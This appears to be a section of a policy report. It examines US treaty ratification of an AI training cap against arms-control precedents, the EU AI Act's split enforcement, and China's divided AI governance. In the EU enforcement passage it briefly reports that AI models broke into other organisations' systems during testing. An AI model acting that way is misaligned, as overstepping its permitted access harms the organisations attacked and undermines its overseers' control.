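| Step | What happened with the Chemical Weapons Convention | Who could stop or delay a training cap |
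|---|---|---|
| Signature | January 1993 | The President or China |
| Senate consent | April 1997, with 28 conditions | The committee chair, the majority leader, or 34 senators if all vote |
| Ratification | April 1997, the day after the vote | The President, or China if it rejects a Senate reservation |
| Implementing law | October 1998 | Either chamber, 41 senators through a filibuster, or the President's veto |
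| Agency rules | December 1999 | The agency, or a court that finds the rules exceed the statute |
| Inspections of companies | 2000 | A judge who refuses a warrant, or the President if the law lets him refuse access |

The President or his representative signs the treaty. By custom, a country that has signed should not defeat the treaty's purpose while it decides whether to ratify. But the signature alone would not stop an American company from starting a larger training run.

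**Senate conditions.** The treaty goes to the Foreign Relations Committee, whose chair can leave it there. Unlike a bill, it does not expire when a Congress ends, so senators can return to it years later. If it reaches the floor, senators can attach conditions by simple majority before the final vote, which requires two-thirds. They might forbid inspectors to copy model weights, bar particular nationalities from the inspection team, or require the President to certify every year that China was complying. China would have to respond to a reservation that changes what the United States has promised, but not to a condition addressed only to the President.

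**Ratification.** Senate consent allows the President to ratify the treaty but does not require him to. He could still decline if he decided that the Senate's conditions had made the agreement no longer worthwhile, or that China had already cheated. If he goes ahead, the two governments exchange formal documents and the treaty takes effect as its text provides.

**Implementing law.** Both chambers must then pass a statute that makes it unlawful to exceed the cap, sets penalties and pays for inspectors. A treaty cannot appropriate money, and lawyers generally agree that it cannot create a crime on its own. The statute would face the same difficulties as domestic AI bills, including competition between committees. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, signed Van Hollen's letter, according to IANS, which may help the statute in that committee. The statute should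 also address export controls, because showing a foreign inspector certain chip or model technology could count as a deemed export.

Supporters could avoid one delay by passing the implementing law first and having it take effect when the treaty does. The Senate would still have to vote separately on the law and the treaty, and opponents could use the vote with the lower threshold to win changes they had failed to get in the other.

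**Agency rules.** Congress would probably have an agency such as the Commerce Department decide how to count operations. Developers now do much of their training in stages, so the agency would have to decide whether to add later reinforcement learning to the first training run. It would also need rules for runs split between datacentres and for new models built by modifying old ones. After *Loper Bright*, a company could ask a court to decide whether the statute supported each rule. If Congress wanted the agency to update the rules as training methods changed, it would need to grant that discretion explicitly.

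**Inspection warrants.** Most companies would probably admit inspectors voluntarily. If one refused, the government could seek an administrative warrant. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that safety inspectors usually need a warrant to enter a private workplace without consent. They can get one without suspecting the owner of anything if they show that they chose the site under a neutral plan, such as visiting every large datacentre once a year.

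Congress could try to allow inspections without warrants by treating datacentres as a closely regulated industry, like gun dealers or mines. That would be legally risky. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court noted that it had recognised only four such industries and refused to add hotels, which have a longer history of close regulation than datacentres.

A challenge inspection is much harder to arrange. Suppose Chinese intelligence believes that a datacentre in Ohio is running a training job above the cap. American officials would have to show a judge probable cause to obtain a criminal warrant, but Beijing might refuse to reveal its sources. The judge could then correctly refuse the warrant, which would deny China the access it was promised. The Chemical Weapons Convention eases this conflict by letting a government take account of its constitutional rules on searches.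 An AI treaty would need a similar clause, together with evidence that governments could share without exposing their sources, such as records of chip deliveries or electricity use.

A datacentre may also hold the data of hundreds of customers who have nothing to do with the training run. A warrant to count chips and read power meters would intrude on them very little, but a warrant to read stored files would intrude a great deal and be easier to challenge. Treaty negotiators therefore have a constitutional as well as a commercial reason to rely on physical measurements wherever these are good enough.

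If this treaty were signed in January 2027 and took as long as the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Commerce Department would issue its rules in December 2033. By then the cap might be the wrong number, because developers keep finding ways to train a given model with fewer operations. Congress can move faster when it is frightened or forced by a deadline.

### The test ban and New START

The Senate can also reject a treaty outright. Clinton signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996, but it needed 67 votes in the Senate, and on 13 October 1999 it got 48, with 51 against and one senator voting "present". Opponents doubted that inspectors could detect every small test, and feared that American weapons would become unreliable if scientists could never explode one. The United States had stopped test explosions in 1992 and kept to that policy for decades after the vote,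 but without the treaty, each President could decide whether to continue it.

An AI treaty would face similar objections. Some senators would doubt that anyone could detect a secret training run in China. Others would worry that the American military would fall behind if the cap applied to it.

The Senate approved New START, a treaty with Russia that limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads, on 22 December 2010 by 71 votes to 26, with 13 Republicans in favour. Democrats had lost badly in the November elections, but the new Congress had not yet started. Obama had helped his case by promising more than $80 billion over ten years to modernise the nuclear weapons complex, which addressed fears that the complex would be neglected under the treaty.

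A President seeking 11 Republican votes for an AI treaty might need a similar bargain, perhaps spending on military AI or cyberdefence. Some treaty supporters would dislike that bargain because it would fund part of the competition they want to slow.

New START survived Trump's first term, although he had criticised it, and lasted until its agreed expiry in February 2026. The 71 Senate votes for ratification may have helped keep the United States in the treaty, but they could not ensure Russia's cooperation. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and inspections, which had stopped during the pandemic, never resumed.

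### A convention the United States has signed

An international AI treaty already exists. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature on 5 September 2024. The Biden administration signed it that day, as did the United Kingdom and the European Union, but Biden left office without asking the Senate for its consent. The convention takes effect once five signatories, including three Council members, have ratified it, and it binds only those that ratify. An American signature without ratification creates no enforceable duty for companies in the United States.

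Ratification would change little for frontier developers. The convention requires governments to make their own use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Each government may either apply the convention's principles directly to private companies or address the risks by other measures. Governments may also exclude activities that protect national security. These options made it easier for countries with very different laws to sign, but they leave the convention with no limit on training and no datacentre inspectors.

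### Whether ratification is worth the trouble

Many people who want an AI agreement see the Senate's two-thirds rule as a reason to avoid a treaty. Their case is fairly strong. The Senate rejected the nuclear test ban treaty, the chemical weapons treaty took more than seven years to lead to inspections of companies, and AI changes faster than nuclear or chemical weapons. A minority of senators from one party could block a treaty that most Americans wanted. Uncertainty about ratification could also discourage China from offering concessions, since the Senate might accept them and then ask for more.

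The political scientist Lisa Martin has argued that the difficulty of getting a treaty through the Senate makes a President's commitment more believable to other governments, because a President who was bluffing would not spend so much effort on Senate votes. Julian Nyarko, a law professor, compared treaties with executive agreements in 2019 and found that treaties tended to last longer. That fits Martin's argument, but Presidents may also choose treaties for the agreements they already expect to last, which would produce some of the same pattern.

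Withdrawals in recent decades weaken the reply. The Senate consented to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty by 93 votes to 5 in 1988, but Trump left it in 2019 without a Senate vote. When President Jimmy Carter ended a defence treaty with Taiwan, members of Congress sued. The Supreme Court dismissed the case, *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979), without deciding whether he needed Congress's agreement, and presidents have withdrawn from treaties without it ever since.

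The Paris climate agreement shows how much less stable a presidential agreement can be. Obama joined it on his own authority, Trump withdrew, Biden rejoined and Trump withdrew again. Other countries could see before each election that the United States might not keep its commitment afterward.

Much of a treaty's credibility probably comes from the law Congress passes to carry it out. If a President left the training-cap treaty, the statute would still forbid American companies to exceed the cap, unless Congress had made the statute depend on the treaty. The President could enforce the statute weakly but could not repeal it. An agreement approved by statute would provide the same protection with the votes of 60 senators instead of 67. That seems the better first choice for an AI agreement, since Congress has to pass a statute anyway. The treaty route would make sense if a President could find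 the extra seven votes quickly, because wide support makes a later repeal less likely.

The American process for approving a treaty also cannot show whether China will comply, however large the Senate majority. Dario Amodei told CBS News in September that the hardest question for American companies was what to do if China did not honour a slowdown, as Common Dreams reported. Inspectors, chip records and satellite images might show whether China was complying.

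### Exit clauses and conditional promises

Arms control treaties usually let a country leave if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. New START required three months' notice, and the Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days. That may be too short for a cap on training. A chip of the Nvidia H100's generation can do roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training, so a company with a million of them could do about 3 × 10^27 operations in 90 days, three times the cap in the example. A government that had prepared its datacentres could finish a forbidden model within about a month of leaving, before the other side had built anything comparable.

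A longer notice period would give the other government time to respond, though a country that felt seriously threatened might ignore it. The treaty could instead require a departing country to keep admitting inspectors for a year. Congress could also restrict withdrawal, as it did in 2023 when it barred the President from leaving NATO without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or an Act of Congress. No court has tested that statute, and a President might claim that the Constitution gives the decision to him.

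Recent proposals differ on when the limits should begin. Senator Bernie Sanders called in September for "a comprehensive treaty" that would pause advanced development and ban superintelligence, comparing it with the nuclear agreement between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev. In 2025, Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to stop the race to superintelligence, published a draft agreement. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limited the scale of training and tracked AI chips. Scher and his colleagues acknowledged that the political will for it did not yet exist. Chang Jun Yan, who studies military affairs in Singapore, was more pessimistic, telling the BBC that an AI deal between the two countries was "next to impossible".

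A conditional treaty would require less at the start. In a 2025 review of international AI proposals, Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten recommended close oversight of any model trained above a compute threshold. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee audits and could halt development if it judged the risks unacceptable. A government that doubts the danger can more easily sign such a treaty because it gives up little unless the danger appears.

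Someone must decide when the condition has been met, and American law makes it hard to leave that decision to an international body. In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), the federal appeals court in Washington held that American judges could not enforce decisions that countries had made under a treaty on the ozone layer after the United States ratified it. Courts would probably treat an order from foreign safety institutes to stop training the same way. Congress could direct an American agency to decide for itself whether the risk was unacceptable, taking the institutes' findings into account, but a President who controlled that agency could then refuse to act.

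Conditions can also make each government wait for the other. The nuclear test ban treaty takes effect only after 44 named countries have ratified it, and it has never taken effect, partly because the Senate voted against it. During the 1997 debate on the chemical weapons treaty, some senators wanted to delay American ratification until Russia had ratified. The Senate rejected that condition, and Russia ratified in November, about six months after the United States.

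The two governments could avoid some of this waiting by declaring their large datacentres first and capping training only after both sides had checked the declarations. Neither would have to stop a training run during the first stage, but each would have to reveal where its largest datacentres are and how many chips they contain. The American datacentres belong to companies that treat such details as trade secrets.

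## Divided authority in the European Union and China

The European Union (EU) and China have very different constitutions from the United States and from each other, but both have struggled to carry out a single AI policy. The EU passed a binding AI law in 2024 and postponed much of it two years later, partly because national governments had not set up the bodies to enforce it. Although China's Communist Party faces no elected opposition, provincial governments built datacentres that often stood idle, and central officials have had trouble persuading Chinese laboratories to give up American chips.

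### Who enforces the EU's AI Act

The EU wanted one set of AI rules for its 27 member states. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, needed the agreement of the European Parliament and of the Council, where ministers from the national governments vote. The Council passes such a law if at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population, vote for it. No single government can veto the law, and governments that vote against it must still obey it. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. It binds companies directly, without a separate statute in each country.

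Several bodies share the enforcement. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes the division since 2 August 2026:

| What the rules cover | Who enforces them |
|---|---|
| General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude | The Commission, through its AI Office |
| AI systems from the same company as the underlying model, or built into the largest online platforms and search engines | The AI Office |
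| Most other AI systems, such as a hiring tool built on another company's model | National authorities |
| AI systems that EU institutions use | The European Data Protection Supervisor |

The Commission can now demand information about a general-purpose model, test it, and require the developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the European market. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers apply wherever the developer is headquartered, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. No American agency has a comparable statute, so the Commerce Department had to rely on export controls when it wanted to restrict Claude Fable 5.

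The Commission sent its first formal requests for information within a month, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. One set covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. A second set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

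The August requests were binding, despite their misleading title, "Simple request for information". A company may ignore a simple request about an ordinary AI system, but the Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model for refusing one.

The Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic information requests about the summer's hacking incidents after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reported that legal experts dispute whether the Act covers those incidents. One difficulty is that the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and the models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. In October the Commission was still reviewing replies, including some from Chinese companies, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار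 الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

The European Commission's model evaluation unit had only 36 staff in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation of at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" its first tool of choice. In these talks it relies on developers to explain their own models, much as the White House does, but the Commission can impose a penalty if the talks fail.

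### Missing authorities and a postponed deadline

Each national government had to name its enforcement authorities by 2 August 2025. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* reported that most were behind schedule a week before the deadline. Euronews (2025) reported that Ireland had named about 15 authorities and was one of the few countries ready that September. By March 2026 the European Commission had listed contact points for only eight of the 27 countries, according to Marcelin's *Enforcement of the AI Act* (2026). The Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* marked three of the eight as provisional.

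By November, six countries, including Austria, Belgium and Hungary, still had not designated an authority, and ten had made only a provisional choice, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Ευρώπη* (2026). At most 11 of the 27 member states therefore completed the task on time. The Commission can take a late government to the EU's Court of Justice, which can eventually fine it. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament, asked the Commission to begin such proceedings. They often take years, and in the meantime people in Austria have no designated authority to which they can send complaints about AI systems.

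The delays also weakened the law itself. The Act's most demanding rules for AI systems cover "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and most were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Legislators explained in the text that delays in technical standards and national preparations had made compliance more burdensome than they expected. The amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

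By failing to prepare, some governments helped delay the high-risk rules for everyone, including countries that were ready, without having to win a vote to repeal them. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, argued in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes were more cosmetic than real and that the EU had only gained time. That is fair about the postponed duties, but legislators also relaxed a rule on training staff to use AI and banned systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent, a ban that has applied since 2 December.

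### What the EU cannot decide

Under the EU's founding treaties, each member state has sole responsibility for its national security. The AI Act therefore excludes systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If France's defence ministry and the French developer Mistral disagreed over terms of use, as the Pentagon and Anthropic did, the AI Act would not settle the dispute.

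This exclusion has limits. In *Privacy International* (2020), the Court of Justice held, over Britain's objection, that EU law applied when Britain made telephone companies hand over bulk data to its intelligence agencies, because the rule imposed duties on private companies. Likewise, the Act still applies to a general-purpose model with civilian customers even if an army also uses it.

National governments also keep most decisions about electricity and land. The EU can pass energy laws, but each country has the right to choose its own energy sources, and environmental measures that affect town planning need every government's consent. Datacentres used 22 per cent of Ireland's metered electricity in 2024. The country's grid operator had already stopped accepting most new datacentres around Dublin, and it did not need the Commission's permission to do so.

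The EU plans to support seven large AI datacentres through a €30 billion programme, but the agency in charge extended the bidding deadline in late October because national governments needed more time. Sedlák reported in *Sliby vs. realita* that the deadline had been postponed before.

Even a united EU would be regulating an industry based mostly elsewhere. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) found no developer headquartered in the EU that had trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. Mistral falls below that threshold. Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, estimated in 2025 that Amazon, Microsoft and Google held about 70 per cent of the European cloud market.

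The EU's main source of power over these companies is access to its 450 million consumers. Of the 20 jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied, only the EU had imposed a binding duty on developers to evaluate their models. They also describe a disagreement about how much such duties affect what developers do in other markets. A developer can cheaply write extra documents for European customers and leave its model unchanged. But safety measures built into the model are expensive to vary between markets, so a developer may apply them everywhere.

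A company can also withhold a model from Europe, which protects Europeans from some of its uses but does not change how the company trains it in California. An American export order can cut off European customers too, as happened in June when one took Fable 5 offline.

### Party, ministries and provinces in China

China's leaders want Chinese companies to catch up with American ones while depending less on American technology. They also want to control what AI models tell the public. No court or legislature can block a decision of the party leadership, but the leadership relies on many other bodies to carry its decisions out:

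| Body | What it controls |
|---|---|
| Party leadership | National priorities, senior appointments, and disputes that lower bodies cannot settle |
| Cyberspace Administration | Registration of public AI services, online content and much of data policy |
| National Development and Reform Commission (the planning commission) | Five-year plans, some large investments, and coordination of computing and energy projects |
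| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Telecoms, electronics and industrial policy for chips |
| Provincial governments | Land, local subsidies, and much of the day-to-day work of carrying out central policy |

In *Policy Making in China* (1988), Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg studied how the government planned energy projects. They found that ministries and provinces held the same rank, so neither could give the other binding orders. Officials had to bargain until they agreed or until a leader with authority over both sides stepped in. Lieberthal later called this system "fragmented authoritarianism".

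Xi has since moved more decisions into party commissions, so the description fits the top of the system less well than it did in 1988. The Cyberspace Administration is both a government agency and the office of a party commission that Xi heads. The leadership also controls officials' careers. On 6 November 2026 the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, removed the industry minister, Li Lecheng. People's Daily Online's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) gave no reason for the removal.

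### Registration without a general AI law

China moved faster than the EU to regulate generative AI. The Cyberspace Administration published draft rules in April 2023, and the final version, issued with six other agencies, took effect that August. A company must pass a security assessment and register before it offers the public an AI service that could influence opinion. The company usually applies to the provincial cyberspace office, which forwards the application to the national one. By the end of March 2025, companies had registered 346 services.

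A technical document from 2024 guides the assessment. A developer should keep at least 2,000 test questions and try a sample of at least 1,000 on the model, which must answer at least 90 per cent of them acceptably. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a separate set of questions that it should not answer. Most of the risks listed in the document concern content, such as calls to overthrow the socialist system, discrimination and violations of privacy. The rules do not cover a model that a company uses only for research or inside its own business, so a laboratory can train a model that is dangerous in other ways without registering it.

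China still has no general AI law. The State Council, China's cabinet, put a draft on its legislative plan in 2023. On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, an official at the planning commission, promised to speed up work on "foundational and comprehensive" AI legislation, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). He gave no date in the remarks Caixin reported.

In the meantime, separate Chinese bodies are writing rules on their own subjects. The copyright administration plans rules on generative AI and training data, according to National Law Review's *China’s 15th Five-Year Plan for Copyright Work Calls for AI Training Data*. Legislators are reviewing a traffic bill that would make carmakers responsible for handling violations by self-driving cars, according to Global Times' *Chinese lawmakers review amendments to Road Traffic Safety Law*.

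The State Council also makes requests of companies. In guidelines on AI and jobs, it encouraged them to warn workers before replacing them and to help those workers retrain (Rai, 2026, *What's inside China's 18-point plan to protect workers from AI job losses?*). Such a request carries more weight in China than a White House pledge does in America, because Chinese companies have fewer ways to resist officials. But workers would find it hard to enforce the request.

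### Foreign chips and idle datacentres

Chinese laboratories want Nvidia's chips because the chips are good for training models. Chinese officials want the laboratories to buy domestic chips so that the United States cannot cut off the supply. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the Cyberspace Administration of China had told large technology companies to stop ordering a chip that Nvidia made for China.

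Several Chinese agencies share control over purchases of Nvidia's H200 chips. In January 2026, Reuters reported that the industry and commerce ministries had approved purchases by DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, but that the planning commission was still settling the conditions.

The quality of domestic chips also limits what Chinese officials can get companies to do. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei chips. The attempt failed for technical reasons, and the company went back to Nvidia chips for training, which delayed the model.

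The provinces caused a different problem, which was underused AI datacentres. Local officials advance their careers partly by attracting investment, and many backed these centres after 2022. Reuters reported in July 2025 that the centres were using only 20 to 30 per cent of their capacity, and that developers had cancelled more than 100 projects in 18 months. Some centres were far from their likely customers or had chips unsuited to those customers' work. That month, Xi publicly asked whether every province had to develop AI, computing power and electric cars.

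The planning commission reviewed the projects, and the industry ministry worked on a network to let the centres sell their spare capacity. In guidelines from October 2026, the party and the cabinet were still warning officials against "swarm-like" rushes into high-tech industries and promised to hold them accountable for major losses from blind investment, according to The Standard's *China vows to curb tech bubbles, keep AI risks in check*. The guidelines also called for more computing power, so a local official could reasonably fear punishment for building too little as well as too much.

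### What Beijing needs from DeepSeek and Alibaba

The Chinese state can require far more of a private laboratory than the American government can. Regulators can keep a laboratory's model off the market or order it to remove content. A 2017 law requires every organisation to assist intelligence work. A company can sue a government agency but cannot ask a court to overturn a decision of the Communist Party. After Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, criticised financial regulators in 2020, they stopped the stock market listing of Alibaba's affiliate Ant. In 2021 the competition regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, about $2.8 billion.

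The Chinese government's powers over private companies are better suited to stopping work than to producing it. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, paid for its early research with the fund's profits. In February 2025, Alibaba promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan on cloud computing and AI over three years. The government could take over either company without the fight over compensation that it would face from American owners, but it would still need the company's researchers to keep inventing. Xi Jinping seems to recognise this, since he invited Liang and Alibaba co-founder Jack Ma to a meeting with entrepreneurs that same month.

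### Ratifying an international agreement

The EU can join treaties in its own name. The Council authorises negotiations, the Commission usually conducts them, and the Council then votes on whether to conclude the agreement. A qualified majority is often enough, but some subjects, including most foreign and security policy, require unanimity. Parliament must also consent to agreements in fields where it shares the power to legislate, as it does for the AI Act.

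If an agreement also covers matters that belong to national governments, every member state normally has to ratify it too. A cap on AI training that included military datacentres would probably need this ratification. The process can be slow, as it has been for the EU's trade agreement with Canada. In October 2016 Wallonia, a Belgian region of about 3.6 million people, held up the signing because Belgium needed its regional governments' consent. Most of the agreement has applied provisionally since September 2017, while national parliaments have taken years to vote.

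In China, the State Council negotiates treaties and the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress ratifies the important ones. The committee rarely defies the leadership. On 6 November 2026, it ratified the agreement establishing the World AI Cooperation Organization.

China can still be slow when its leaders choose to wait. It signed the nuclear test ban treaty in 1996 and, like the United States, has never ratified it. China and the United States signed and ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention at the same time, but China had issued rules for its chemical industry in December 1995, almost three years before Congress passed the American law. A Chinese leader can therefore prepare companies for an AI treaty sooner than an American President can. Other governments would have less assurance that China would keep to the treaty, because no Chinese court or legislature could hold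 the leadership to it.

### Speed, reversal and correcting mistakes

Governments outside the United States also depend on people who can frustrate a policy. American opponents can usually oppose a policy openly, by voting against it or suing. European governments can too, but some delayed the AI Act by not preparing for it. A Chinese official who cannot oppose a policy may carry it out badly or too enthusiastically.

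The EU took more than five years to get from the Commission's first proposal in April 2021 to the start of its enforcement powers over general-purpose models, while China's rules on generative AI took four months. This comparison overstates China's speed, because the EU was writing a much broader law with fines and rights of appeal, and China has not passed a law of that kind since putting one on its legislative plan in 2023. China regulates fastest when one agency leads and the others have little at stake.

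AI policy is harder to reverse in the EU than in the United States. Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office, but a new Commission president could not revoke the AI Act, because Parliament and the Council would have to amend it. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf warned in 1988 of a "joint-decision trap", in which a bad policy survives because changing it requires the consent of governments that benefit from it. The EU avoided the trap in 2026. It passed its amendments in about eight months, probably because few governments wanted the high-risk duties to start before they were ready, but an amendment with clear losers would take longer.

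Chinese leaders can reverse a failed policy without a vote, but only once they know it has failed. In *High Wire* (2024), the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argues that they often find out late. In her account, regulators neglect a problem until the leadership signals alarm, then compete to look strict, and few subordinates want to report the damage. The treatment of technology companies after 2020 fits this pattern. In the EU, the Commission publishes a list of countries that have missed their deadline, and members of the European Parliament can complain in the press. This publicity makes mistakes easier to find, but it has not yet made the governments act.

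Divided authority can also help a government learn. The political scientist Sebastian Heilmann has shown that China's leaders often let a few localities test a policy before adopting it nationally. These tests are useful only if the localities try different things, but in the datacentre boom too many provinces copied the same investment.
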